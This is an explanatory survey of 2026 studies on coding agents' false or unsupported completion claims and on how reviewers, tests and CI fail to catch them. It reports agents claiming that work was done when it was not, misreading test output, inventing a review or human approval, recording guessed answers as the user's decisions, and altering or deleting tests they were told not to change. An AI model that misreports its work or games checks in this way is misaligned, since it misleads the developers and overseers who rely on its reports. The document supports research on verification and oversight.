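# Coding agents' false claims of finished work, and why reviewers accept them

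## What a completion claim is and what checking one involves

Coding agents are programs built around a large language model that can read files, write and run code, and use command-line tools. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) dates the first of them to around 2023 and their wide use to early 2025, and cites an estimate that annualised spending on AI coding applications had reached $34 billion by September 2026. A developer describes a task, the agent works on it for a minute to several hours, and at the end it writes a work report, a short account of what it did and found. The report usually contains at least one completion claim, a statement that work is done, such as "all tests pass" or "the bug is fixed".

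Some of these claims are false because the records of the run or the state of the code contradict them. Others are unsupported, meaning that they go further than the records establish but may still be true. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of a sample of 435 work reports. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found misreported status in 23% of the episodes in which developers pushed back against an agent. Whether a false claim does any damage depends on the reviewer, who may be a person, another model or a program that decides whether to accept the work.

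### How a run ends

The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, runs the loop in which it works, and determines when a task counts as finished. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model its instructions and the user's request. The model responds with either a tool call, such as a command to run, or a message for the user. If it responds with a tool call, the harness carries out the call, adds the output to the text and queries the model again. The loop can repeat for hundreds of calls. It ends when the model writes a message without another tool call, and control returns to the user. The trajectory is the full record of the run, including its messages, commands, tool outputs and file changes.

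The loop ends when the model stops calling tools, which it can do without having run the tests. In experiments with seven coding models, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, found that after only 6 to 14% of the turns in which agents edited files did they run a recognisable checking command before the next such turn or the end of the run. When a conversation grows past a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, so the model may write its work report without access to the original output of its early commands.

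In many agent frameworks, the controlling software marks a step complete based only on the agent's report, then starts the next one (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026, *Bounded Loops*).

People also rely on the agent's report. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 and found that they rarely watched an agent while it worked. They reviewed the work afterwards. Some took shortcuts, such as skimming the agent's summary of its changes or treating passing tests as proof that the code was right, because agents produce a lot of code, code written by someone else is slow to read, and every correction means rereading all of it in case the agent changed something else. One developer did approve every line, because colleagues made decisions that relied on knowing exactly how the code worked.

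Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers mostly handed over small tasks, for which a glance may well be enough, but relying on a glance is riskier on longer jobs. Yang and colleagues point to developers who hand off a task and come back to a report, and to agents that resume a task in a fresh session with only the earlier notes. Whoever continues from those notes may never recheck a false claim in them.

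### Three claims and what would settle each

"The tests pass", "the bug is fixed" and "the requirements are met" are different claims, though they can sound equivalent. Each needs its own check, because an agent can be right about one and wrong about the others. Superpowers' *Verification Before Completion*, an instruction file for coding agents, lists the evidence each kind of claim requires and the evidence that is not enough.

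The claim about tests is the narrowest. A test is a small program that runs part of the code and compares the result with an expected one, and a project's tests together make up its suite. A fresh run of the whole suite on the final code settles the claim, if somebody reads the complete output. An earlier run does not count, because any later edit may have broken something. Agents do make mistakes here. *AgentSWE* (2026), a study in which coding agents build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with their trajectories. In four of six reports on newly created agents that the trajectories contradicted, the builder vouched for code, or for a path through it, that had never run in its final form.

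A check can also mislead when the agent reads only part of its output. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, the agent ran a linter, a program that scans code for errors and style faults. It filtered the output for "Checked", which left a line giving the number of files and showing that no automatic fixes had been made, and then reported "All clean". The linter can print that same line when it has found problems, and a later check found a formatting error.

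To check whether a bug is fixed, a reviewer has to go back to the original symptom, usually with a test that fails before the change and passes after it. If a calendar program crashes on 29 February and the agent writes a test for 1 March, the test would pass on both the broken and the repaired code, so it is no evidence about the crash. Seeing a test fail before the change shows that it can detect the bug. If it then passes with nothing else altered, the reviewer has grounds to credit the change. Lecture slides from UT Austin list test order among the things that make completion claims falsifiable.

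An agent can fix a bug and pass every test without building what the developer wanted. According to the same slides, "a green suite," meaning one in which every test passes, "cannot prove that the wrong feature is the right feature." To check for this, the reviewer needs a list of requirements and a separate check of each. An engineer at Anthropic describes a harness that worked this way. Before each stage of a project, one agent proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and a second agent reviewed the proposal. Once the stage was built, the second agent clicked through the running application and tested it against the agreed criteria. In a project to build a program for making video games, the level editor stage had 27 criteria. When a single agent built such a program from the same prompt without this arrangement, the result looked right at first, but the characters that appeared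 on the screen didn't respond to input.

A checklist covers only what somebody wrote down. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues about requirements that usually go unstated, such as security, performance and ease of maintenance. One developer argued that nobody would need to read an agent's code if the specification captured everything the product's designers wanted and the tests were sure to be good, but few projects come close to meeting those conditions.

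### One repair, checked four ways

A reviewer can read the work report, the changes or the trajectory, or run the work. Yang and colleagues open with a database repair that illustrates how these checks differ.

A user's server kept reporting missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that sets up the database's schema (the definition of its tables) and wrote: "This ensures tables exist before the checkpoint and shadow indexers try to query them." The indexers were the parts of the program that needed the tables. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined the routine and found the cause only after the user objected. The routine processed the SQL setup commands in chunks and discarded any chunk that began with a comment. Every chunk did, so the new calls created no tables.

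Someone reading only the report would have found a specific, plausible sentence that named the right components. Nothing in its wording revealed the fault. At most, a careful reader might have noticed that it gave a reason to expect success but no observation of it.

By reading the changed code, the reviewer could have confirmed that the agent had added the calls. To find the fault, the reviewer would have had to follow those calls into the routine, notice the rule about comments and compare it with the text of the schema. The rule looks harmless, since it is presumably there to skip chunks that contain only a comment. But if a comment line sits above the command that creates a table, the routine drops the command too. Good reviewers do catch such faults, but this takes close attention, which is hard to sustain through a long list of changes.

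With the trajectory, the reviewer can check what the agent had observed before it wrote that sentence. The relevant evidence would be a command, run after the last edit, that started the server or listed the tables. Yang and colleagues classify the claim as inferring a working result from an intermediate step, here the presence of the initialisation calls. A reviewer could spot that unsupported inference in the trajectory without noticing the rule about comments. Reading further would not have shown whether the tables existed, unless the agent had run a command to check.

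Restarting the server answered that question, and the user could see that the repair had failed without knowing any SQL. But to run the work, a reviewer needs a working copy of the program with its data and services, and has to choose the right thing to run. A test that confirms only that the program calls the setup routine would have failed before the agent's change and passed after it, even though the tables were still missing. A test that started from an empty database and then queried one of the tables would have failed both times.

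Running the work does not replace the other checks, because some claims are about what the agent did during the run. If an agent writes that it ran the full test suite before finishing, a reviewer can confirm this only from the trajectory, since running the suite again shows only whether it passes now.

### Who checks, and how a verdict goes wrong

Review designs differ in which of these activities they assign, and to whom. A judge is a model that reads the report, the changes or the whole trajectory and gives a verdict without running anything. A critic is a separate model that starts with a fresh context, can run its own checks and returns its findings to the agent that did the work. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the critics could access the agent's live workspace but were not allowed to modify the deliverable. Some received the task and the changes, and others also received the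 trajectory.

A gate is a check, usually a program, that must pass before the harness marks a task as done. Bhardwaj and colleagues also require that the agent be unable to write to it. Zhang and colleagues use the term more loosely, applying "completion gate" to a message that sends the agent back to check its own work.

All of these reviewers can accept wrong work (a false accept) or reject correct work (a false reject). Avoiding only one of these errors is easy, since a reviewer who accepts everything never makes a false reject. The share of accepted work that is wrong also depends on how often the agent is wrong. Suppose an agent gets 30 of 100 tasks wrong, and a reviewer accepts 20% of the wrong work and rejects 10% of the correct work. The reviewer then accepts 6 wrong tasks and 63 correct ones, so about 9% of the accepted work is wrong. If a weaker agent gets 60 of 100 tasks wrong,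 that share rises to 25% with the same reviewer.

False accepts are also harder to notice than false rejects. A false reject leaves a complaint that someone can investigate and find baseless, but after a false accept, as Bhardwaj and colleagues point out, the system records a success and nothing prompts anyone to look again. A team that judges its reviewers by the complaints it hears will therefore tend to miss the false accepts.

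Whether to accept the work is a separate question from whether to believe the report. An agent can accurately report that a job is half done, or finish the job but misreport how it did so.

A completion claim can be false without any intent to deceive. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, defines "false success" as a mismatch between an agent's claim of completion and the state of the system it worked on, and compares it to hallucination, in which a language model produces fluent but untrue statements. Advani distinguishes it from honest failure, in which the agent acknowledges that it could not finish. Such admissions seem fairly trustworthy, since none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure in *AgentSWE* conflicted with the records.

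The Superpowers instruction file equates claiming completion without verification with dishonesty. That may work well as a rule for agents, but a trajectory can't establish that an unverified claim was dishonest. In the database case, the agent made a real edit, drew a wrong conclusion from it and, once challenged, found the mistake itself. The engineer at Anthropic observed that agents asked to evaluate their own work tend to praise it confidently even when it is plainly mediocre, which fits an ordinary bias at least as well as it fits deceit. Whether the cause is bias or deceit matters little for most reviews, because restarting the server gives the same result either way. It would matter more for evidence the agent produced, since an agent trying to hide a failure could also write tests that avoid it.

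## False completion claims in real developer sessions

Three research groups measured false completion claims in ordinary programming work in 2026, and their headline figures range from 0.1% to 37%. All three used data from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions with command-line agents, so the studies overlap. Because the developers in SWE-chat had installed a logging tool and agreed to publish their logs, the results represent early adopters on public projects better than they do company programmers.

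### The claims that users challenged

To study what agents get wrong when they describe their own work, Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 passages that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting. They kept a claim only if the user had challenged it and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error, which left 395 claims. Because an agent may admit to an error it didn't make, they also checked each claim against the records of the run. The records were inconclusive for 56 claims. Two authors independently sorted the other 339 into four categories and eleven subtypes, with good agreement (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.757, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

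In 235 of the 339 claims, or 69.3%, the agent overstated what the work had achieved. In the largest group, 110 claims, the agent announced something as complete when a required part was missing. One user had asked for a fix to a pull request, a set of changes proposed for a project's code. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done." But it had pushed to the main repository instead of the contributor's own copy, which held the branch the pull request tracked. The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts.

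Another 71 claims were about behaviour under a condition that the code did not handle. In one session the agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see every finding. The search page set its own limit of 100 on every request, so the new default never applied.

In 56 claims, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof of the final one, as in the database repair described earlier. In another case, a plugin started in 19 milliseconds against a mock client, a stand-in for the real program, so the agent assured the user that it would start normally. The plugin hung when the user tried it.

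The other three categories are much smaller:

- Misreported observations account for 45 claims (13.3%). An agent added four to-do files to a folder that held six and reported a total of 14.
- Faulty technical explanations account for 42 (12.4%). An agent blamed silent audio on one browser function, though nothing it had observed separated that function from the rest of the audio code.
- Misattributed evidence accounts for 28 (8.3%). After pushing a fix, an agent reported that the production service was "deployed and healthy". The health check it relied on described the previous version, and the new build had not started.

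(The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims fall into two categories.)

The agents in these examples rarely invented evidence. The 225 tests did pass, and the production service was healthy. A reviewer looking for fabrication will find real commits and test output, and may stop there. It is more useful to check whether the evidence concerns the right version, in the right place, under the conditions the user cares about.

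After a challenge, resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes. The medians were 3 turns and 5.57 minutes, and a tenth of the cases took more than 32 minutes. These times are a poor measure of human effort because they cover only the time when the model was responding or its tools were running, and not the time before the user's next message, when the developer might have been reading, testing or doing something else. They also include repairs, such as pushing the changes to the right copy of the repository, that would have taken time even if the agent had honestly reported that the delivery was unfinished.

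Users also expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in a sample from other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction was presumably about broken software rather than the agent's false report.

This collection includes only claims that users challenged, so its categories describe the errors that people notice. Some errors are much easier to notice than others. Among the challenged cases, a user would see a plugin hang, but a missing index on one kind of database table might go unnoticed for months. The true mix of false claims could therefore be quite different from the mix among these 339.

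### How common they are

The 37% figure given earlier comes from a separate random sample. Yang and colleagues drew 500 SWE-chat sessions and took one report from each where they could, leaving 435 after exclusions. One author checked the claims in each report against the records, whether or not the user had objected, and another verified the labels. Of the 435 reports, 162 had at least one false or unsupported claim, and 100 of those had two or more.

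The 37% is a rate per report, and reports contain many claims. The 409 reports that the team later used to evaluate FaithDetector, its automated claim checker, contained 2,356 claims that could be confirmed or refuted from the records, nearly six per report. An agent that gets most of its claims right can therefore still produce a faulty report fairly often. The true share of faulty reports may be higher than 37%, because claims that could not be confirmed or refuted did not count against a report.

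Nobody has directly measured how many of these claims users challenged, but a rough comparison is possible. SWE-chat held 5,785 sessions when Tang and colleagues analysed it. If the 1,221 passages are all the inaccurate self-reporting they found there, at most 21% of sessions can contain a challenged report. But when one report was picked at random from each sampled session, 37% of those reports were faulty. Many faulty claims therefore probably drew no objection. Some of them will have been unsupported but true, which would give the user nothing to object to, and the method that found the 1,221 passages will have missed some complaints.

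Tang and colleagues studied a larger collection of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, with a little over a quarter of the sessions coming from SWE-chat. They used a language model to extract episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or pushed back. A second pass discarded episodes that the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118. Agents had misreported their own work in 23% of these, the figure given earlier. In one such episode, a developer asked for an item-by-item check that a task was finished and working. The agent replied that all ten subtasks were in place, but the developer reported a database error from a missing column in the next message.

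The figure is a share of complaints, not of sessions. Like the 339 claims, it leaves out anything a developer fixed without comment or never noticed.

Misreporting's share of episodes rose between February 2025 and April 2026, but this is weaker evidence of a growing problem than it appears. The overall rate of episodes per user message fell over the same months, so the rate of false reports could have held steady or declined while their share rose. The later months also contain more terminal sessions, where misreporting makes up 26.66% of episodes, compared with 20.36% in code editor sessions. The share also rose within each setting, but neither rise was statistically significant.

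*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the AI research organisation Transluce, looked for a more serious problem, agents overselling their work. A language model read each session and judged whether a reasonable user would come away with a materially better picture than the transcript supported and, if so, whether the case was severe. It found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions (about 86) and in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own programming work (a handful).

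The full instructions to the judge, printed in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, reserved "severe" for flagrant conduct or serious consequences, such as untested code going live or a false report covering an irreversible deletion. Reporting success after reading a failing test counts as flagrant, but misreading a log and reporting the mistake in good faith does not. The judge had to resolve unknowns in the agent's favour.

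In some of the severe cases, agents claimed that a review agent had approved their work when it had not, said that a review had passed before it finished, or invented a human's approval. Anyone who relies on such a report has less reason to check the work, because they will think an independent check has already taken place.

In another severe case, a planning tool meant to interview the user was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent filled in a choice for each one and saved the choices as the user's decisions in a file that later agents would treat as settled. When the agent presented a summary of these decisions, the user asked where the answers had come from.

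The users, tasks and models all differed between the two collections, so the data can't show how much each contributed to the large gap between 1.8% and 0.1%. The judge could also miss omissions, which Zhang found harder to catch than active misstatements because spotting them meant checking the whole transcript for something that was not there. For example, one agent called a pull request ready to merge without having launched the required review agents.

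The 37% and 1.8% figures are compatible because the 1.8% counts only severe cases. The 37% is a share of reports and the 1.8% is a share of sessions, but this difference can't explain the gap, because a session can contain several reports and counting by session should therefore raise the rate. The miscounted to-do list would count toward the 37% but is far too minor to count toward the 1.8%.

In one of the worked examples for Transluce's judge, an agent listed a new navigation link under "Verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. The judge's criteria count this as overselling, but not as severe, since the user could check by glancing at the page. If the two SWE-chat samples are comparable, severe cases occur in roughly one in twenty of the sessions that contain a false or unsupported claim. The 37% figure is more useful for deciding whether to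 read reports sceptically, while the 1.8% figure better indicates how often a false report comes with serious harm or blatant misconduct.

### What maintainers do with agents' pull requests

Session logs show the developer who gave the agent its task. Pull requests show the next step, when the person deciding whether to merge the changes receives the agent's description of them, and public projects record the outcome. But a rejection alone is poor evidence that somebody caught a false claim. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that 83.8% of agents' pull requests were accepted, compared with 91.0% of people's, and traces most rejections to circumstances such as another developer having already made the change.

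The most direct study of false descriptions is *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, by Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026). They scored 23,247 closed pull requests from five agents on how well the description matched the code. The score depended on whether the description's length suited the amount of code changed, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording fitted the type of task. They classed 406 of the pull requests (1.7%) as strongly inconsistent.

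Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. The flagged ones they merged took 55.8 hours on average, compared with 16.0 hours for the others. Gong and colleagues conclude that unreliable descriptions undermine trust. However, the breakdown by agent makes it hard to argue that maintainers catch most of these descriptions.

| Agent | Flagged pull requests | Accepted when flagged | Accepted otherwise |
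|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 234 | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| OpenAI Codex | 128 | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Cursor | 31 | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Devin | 11 | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| Claude Code | 2 | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| All five | 406 | 28.3% | 80.0% |
| All except Copilot | 172 | 62% | 82% |

The last row is recalculated from the rows above it. Copilot supplied more than half of the flagged pull requests, and maintainers merged only eight of those. They merged about 62% of the flagged pull requests from the other four agents combined. Maintainers were still less likely to merge flagged pull requests than unflagged ones, even after controlling for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change.

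Copilot's figure may reflect pull requests that contained little or no code. The study advises reviewers to check that a pull request is not empty and to look for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress) or a line saying that the agent is starting work, which suggests that some of the flagged pull requests fit that description. A maintainer can close an empty pull request without having to detect a false claim.

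Not all of the flagged pull requests contain false completion claims. When the researchers classified 432 partly or wholly mismatched pull requests by hand, 45.4% described changes that the code lacked. Others left out significant changes or used placeholder text. On a hand-labelled sample, about a quarter of the score's flags were wrong, and it missed 45% of the real mismatches. Some false descriptions are therefore among the unflagged pull requests, and the acceptance rate for those descriptions is unknown.

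The longer merge times are just as hard to interpret. They are based on 115 merged pull requests, and the difference was statistically significant only for Codex. A delay might mean that somebody was checking the claims or that nobody had looked yet. Flagged pull requests drew slightly fewer reviews and comments than the others, which doesn't suggest long arguments about the description. Gong and colleagues count the extra 40 hours as wasted effort, but they measured only elapsed time.

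To find out whether people accept false claims, researchers have to test the claims after the decision. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Merged, Not Measured* for pull requests described as making software faster. They collected 1,262 of these from six agents, opened up to October 2025. Maintainers had merged 57% of those that were closed. The researchers then rebuilt 30 merged ones and timed the code before and after the change. The improvement held up in 18, three were faster by less than claimed, and nine showed no significant gain or ran slower.

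Maintainers had therefore accepted 12 of the 30 changes even though those 12 did not deliver the promised improvement. The proportion won't carry over to pull requests in general, because the sample included only changes that were practical to run and that also altered a test. But running the code did confirm that these 12 were false accepts. In another case, reading the code was enough to find the failure. An agent's 19-line change to wavesurfer.js, an audio library, was supposed to store frequency data so that zooming would not recompute it. The new code checked a stored value that it never set, so zooming still recomputed the data. The project's owner merged the change four minutes after opening it, without a comment.

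That merge was typical of merges by people who approve their own agent's work. Of 306 such merges, 209 happened within an hour, and 97% of those 209 had no text written by a human.

Qi and colleagues re-ran 23 rejected changes that had come with a measurement, and only six achieved at least half the claimed speed-up. Two of the 23 did not contain the change they described. But the rejections are weak evidence of careful checking, because 61% of all 480 gave no reason and only 3% of the discussions included a request for a measurement. Maintainers may have tested some of these changes privately. Still, acceptance seems to have depended more on the agent's history than on evidence. The acceptance rate rose from about a third to 70% with the agent's record of earlier merges in the same repository, and it was no higher for pull requests that included tests or measurements.

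A reviewer can sometimes catch a false claim with one question, without having to run anything. On a project that modifies the game Skyrim, Copilot proposed storing certain lookups to save time. When a reviewer asked what this would save in practice, the agent conceded that "the performance gains are much smaller than initially described." The pull request was closed within four hours of opening.

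*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests in popular repositories had no recorded review. Another 7,625 (about 23%) had reviews only from other agents, which leaves about 16% with a recorded review by a person. Maintainers may have read some of the others without leaving a comment.

Review habits may have changed since then. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human baseline of about 14% by early 2026. But much of this review is not independent. In 40.1% of agents' pull requests, only the developer who had started the agent examined the work, compared with 21.5% for pull requests written by people. That developer may well know the task best, but may also have read the agent's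 report and believed it. Agarwal and colleagues add that whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether this developer counts as a reviewer.

Developers describe themselves as more careful than these records suggest. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, of whom 61.1% said they require more evidence for AI-written pull requests than for human ones. If doubts remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written pull request, and 19.4% said they would block a human one. The paper also summarises an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept individual code changes labelled as written by a person or by an AI. The label had no detectable effect, but developers accepted more of the incorrect changes when the code was harder to follow.

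## When the tests pass and the work is still wrong

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) reports that, across ten current models, 8.3% of submissions that followed a passing test run failed the study's hidden tests, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. A passing run therefore gave little information about whether an agent's code was right, though some developers treat it as proof.

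### Twenty requests in a row

Cuadron and Gupta of Amazon built their benchmark from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects, which they cut into 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests. Each request reproduces a change that the project's developers made and wrote tests for. A language model turned those tests into a written specification, which the agent receives without the tests. The agent edits the code, runs whatever checks it likes and submits when it judges that the code meets the specification. A separate program then runs the hidden tests, some of which check the new behaviour while others check that existing features still work.

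Cuadron and Gupta call a submission a silent miss if it fails the tests for its own request. The agent has handed in the work as complete and gets no sign that anything is wrong. They call a submission a regression if it breaks a test that used to pass. Whatever the result, the next request starts a new conversation but keeps the code from the previous one.

Agents that started from correct code completed about 95% of single requests. After a whole chain of requests, the code passed every hidden test only 51% of the time on average, ranging from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. Even a 5% failure rate adds up over 20 requests, and requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from correct code. Only 27% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again.

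### What the agents' own tests revealed

The agents ran tests before 97% of their 55,487 submissions, and 59% of the failed submissions came after a passing run. Submissions failed 8.3% of the time after a passing run and 8.6% of the time overall. The overall rate includes submissions with a passing run, so comparing the two rates slightly understates the value of a passing run. These figures put the failure rate without a passing run at about 9%, so a passing run lowered the risk of failure by less than one percentage point.

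To see which habits went with better work, Cuadron and Gupta also drew 600 submissions by five models from earlier runs. Half were silent misses and half had passed the hidden tests. Because the researchers chose that split, the sample can't show how often a habit leads to a miss, but it can show whether the habit was more common among the misses. Agents had run the repository's own test suite before 255 of the 300 misses and not before the other 45, which gives odds of 5.7 to 1. For accepted work the numbers were 240 and 60, or 4 to 1. The odds ratio, which is the first odds divided by the second, is about 1.4. A ratio of 1 would mean no association, and a ratio below 1 would mean the habit went with fewer misses.

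| Before submitting, the agent | Silent misses | Accepted work | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran any tests | 99.7% | 98.7% | not given |
| Ran the repository's suite | 85.0% | 80.0% | 1.44 (0.90–2.29) |
| Ended on a passing run | 78.0% | 73.0% | 1.33 (0.91–1.98) |
| Ended on a passing run and claimed success | 61.3% | 49.7% | 1.71 (1.21–2.42) |
| Saw a test fail at some point | 76.7% | 62.3% | 2.08 (1.41–3.07) |
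| Wrote a test | 21.7% | 10.0% | 2.56 (1.57–4.62) |

The intervals for running the suite and for ending on a passing run include 1, so the data are consistent with no association. Their lower ends are 0.90 and 0.91, which leaves little room for a benefit. The pattern in the bottom two rows is more likely to arise because agents write more tests and see more failures on hard requests, which they also get wrong more often, than because writing tests causes mistakes.

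These findings don't show that testing is useless. Almost every agent in the study tested its work, so there is no untested group for comparison, and the agents presumably fixed many errors that their tests exposed. The mistakes left at submission are mostly ones those tests could not detect. Reviewers see the work only at submission, so for them a passing test run is weak evidence that the work is right.

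In at least 43 of the 300 misses (14.3%), the agent's output named a test that later failed in grading, and the last mention of that test still showed a failure. The true number is probably higher, because agents often print only summary lines. Anyone who searched the trajectory for failing tests could have caught these misses without running anything.

Some of the failures were not the agent's fault. A language model re-ran 1,733 doubtful cases among the 4,787 failed requests in the main runs, and attributed 795 (17% of all failures) to hidden tests that were stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. No human has yet checked whether the specifications are adequate. If hidden tests caused a similar share of the failures in the smaller sample, that would pull the odds ratios towards 1, but not by enough to hide a strong benefit from testing.

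Agents could repair many mistakes that they had failed to notice. When they were told after each failed request only that outside verification had failed, and got one attempt at a repair, average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. In a separate test with GPT-5.6, naming the failing tests raised the share of misses repaired in one round from 30% to 46%. The bare message also added 47 to 294 model calls per chain and raised by 3 to 9 points the share of chains in which a working test broke. Wrongly rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most 2 points.

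Those messages relied on hidden tests, which a working team does not have. Cuadron and Gupta therefore asked each of the ten models to review 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong. The models could write and run their own tests. Seven models accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong implementations, and the other three rejected 41 to 58% of the correct ones.

### How a true report of passing tests can mislead

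In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) asks two separate questions about a check, whether it ran properly on the intended code and whether it can tell acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. "Tests pass" can mislead if the answer to either is no.

Sometimes the agent runs the wrong tests. In 184 of the 300 misses in the BOBA sample, the agent's last run passed and it claimed success. In 91 of these, that run covered only the agent's own script or a few selected tests. Testing only the new feature is not enough either. In 24% of the failures in the main runs, the submission passed every hidden test for its own request and broke only older functionality.

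Sometimes the tests never start. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes an attempted repair to Django, a web framework, by the small open model Devstral Small 2. The agent edited a function that the test runner itself calls, using a name it had not imported. The runner crashed before it reached either of the two requested checks, but the agent still said it had fixed the problem. When Gao worked around the crash, both checks ran and failed.

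An agent can also get a clean result by omitting or changing tests. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) gave agents 101 long assignments in a simulated software company. *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in 15 of the 94 assignments that forbade changes to existing tests, agents altered or deleted test code anyway. While building their benchmark, Cuadron and Gupta let a model repair broken test environments. An audit found that some environments rewrote test results or treated the reference solution as a special case. They dropped all 32 flagged environments, and their grader now counts a skipped, deleted or renamed test as a failure.

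Even when the full suite runs untouched, it may not cover the requirement. Another of Gao's Django cases concerned a wrapper around an output stream. Calling the wrapper's flush method should have pushed any waiting text to the stream, but it had no effect. The official test wrote some text, called flush, wrote more text and then checked whether the underlying stream had been flushed at any point. Qwen3-Coder-30B, another small open model, made every write flush the stream but left the flush method broken. The test passed because the writes had flushed the stream. The patch also caused crashes on streams without a flush method, which had worked before.

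That test failed before the change and passed after it, as it also did for a correct repair by Devstral, so the result could not distinguish a working repair from a broken one. Gao told them apart by clearing the record of earlier flushes and then calling the flush method alone. These cases show how a check can fail, but they don't establish how often that happens.

Tests can also be out of date. In one BOBA chain, an early request was to remove the colon that a library wrote after the name in named entries, but the project's visible tests still expected it. Two requests later, Claude Fable 5, with no memory of the change, noticed the failing tests, put the colon back and reported "All 87 tests pass". This undid work that the hidden tests had already accepted. The benchmark made the mistake easier by keeping the developers' updated tests out of the repository, but the nine other models completed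 the same request at the first attempt.

### When the local run differs from the shared build

Many projects rerun their checks on a shared server whenever somebody proposes a change, a practice called continuous integration (CI). *"Tests Pass" Is a Claim, Not a Fact* (Holloran, 2026) draws on five months of running a group of coding agents and describes several cases in which agents reported passing tests but CI failed within minutes. One day, two agents separately reorganised a CI configuration file and reported that the tests passed. Both changes failed in CI because some of the project's tests read that file and check the names of its jobs. One agent admitted it had read only the end of the test output.

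More often, the agents had honestly run a different set of checks:

- CI ran a stricter code-quality check than the ordinary lint command. In one batch, two of seven pull requests failed it.
- CI checked the types of values throughout the code, test files included, while the local test runner ignored types.
- An import worked in development and in tests but broke in the production build, which moves files around.
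- The agent's machine had version 24 of Node, the program that runs the code, while the project specified version 26. All 3,933 tests passed locally, but one failed twice in CI because the newer version was fast enough to read a cookie in the same millisecond in which it was due to expire.

Holloran now requires agents to run the same commands as CI and to include the test runner's exact summary line in their reports, such as "Tests 3933 passed (3933)". To copy that line, an agent has to find the end of the actual run. A person can then compare the line with the CI log in a few seconds.

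The pasted line is an easy remedy for careless reading, and it might also have exposed some of the 43 BOBA misses in which the agent's last output about a test still showed a failure. It would not have helped with the Node problem, because all 3,933 tests had passed on the agent's machine. It also would not have helped with the 93 BOBA misses in which the agent claimed success after the repository's whole suite had passed, because the agent could have pasted an accurate line even though its work was wrong.

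The line also doesn't show which version of the code the agent tested or whether it edited anything afterwards. An agent could shorten the test suite or invent the line, though Holloran attributes the false reports to loose summaries rather than deception. Holloran doesn't say how many false reports there were before and after the change, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Running the same commands as CI does more to prevent the mismatches in the list, provided the agent's machine also has the right software versions. Even a matching result can become outdated. One pull request passed a security audit at 03:13 and failed it at 03:20, with no change to the code, because somebody had published a new warning in between.

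### Passing tests and finished work

Even good tests written by a project's own maintainers cover only part of what they want. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an early demonstration of this in its August 2025 *Research Update*. It tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests, which the agent had not seen, in 38% of runs. METR then reviewed 15 of the resulting changes by hand and found none that a maintainer could merge as it stood.

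Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or substandard documentation, three had formatting or type errors, and one had a fault in its core function that the maintainers' tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each one ready to merge, about a third of the time the original tasks had taken. METR's staff, not the maintainers, made these judgements, and both projects have unusually strict standards. Four changes by one early-2025 model are too few to establish a rate, but they show that code can pass well-made tests and still need substantial work.

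Xuan tested models from late 2026 on much larger jobs. In SWE-CoWork, an agent starts with a short briefing and must gather the remaining requirements from 26 simulated colleagues and the company's records. Cornelißen reports that the reference solutions add almost 3,000 lines of code on average. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9% of the hidden tests for new behaviour but completed only 8 of the 101 assignments. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% and completed 7.

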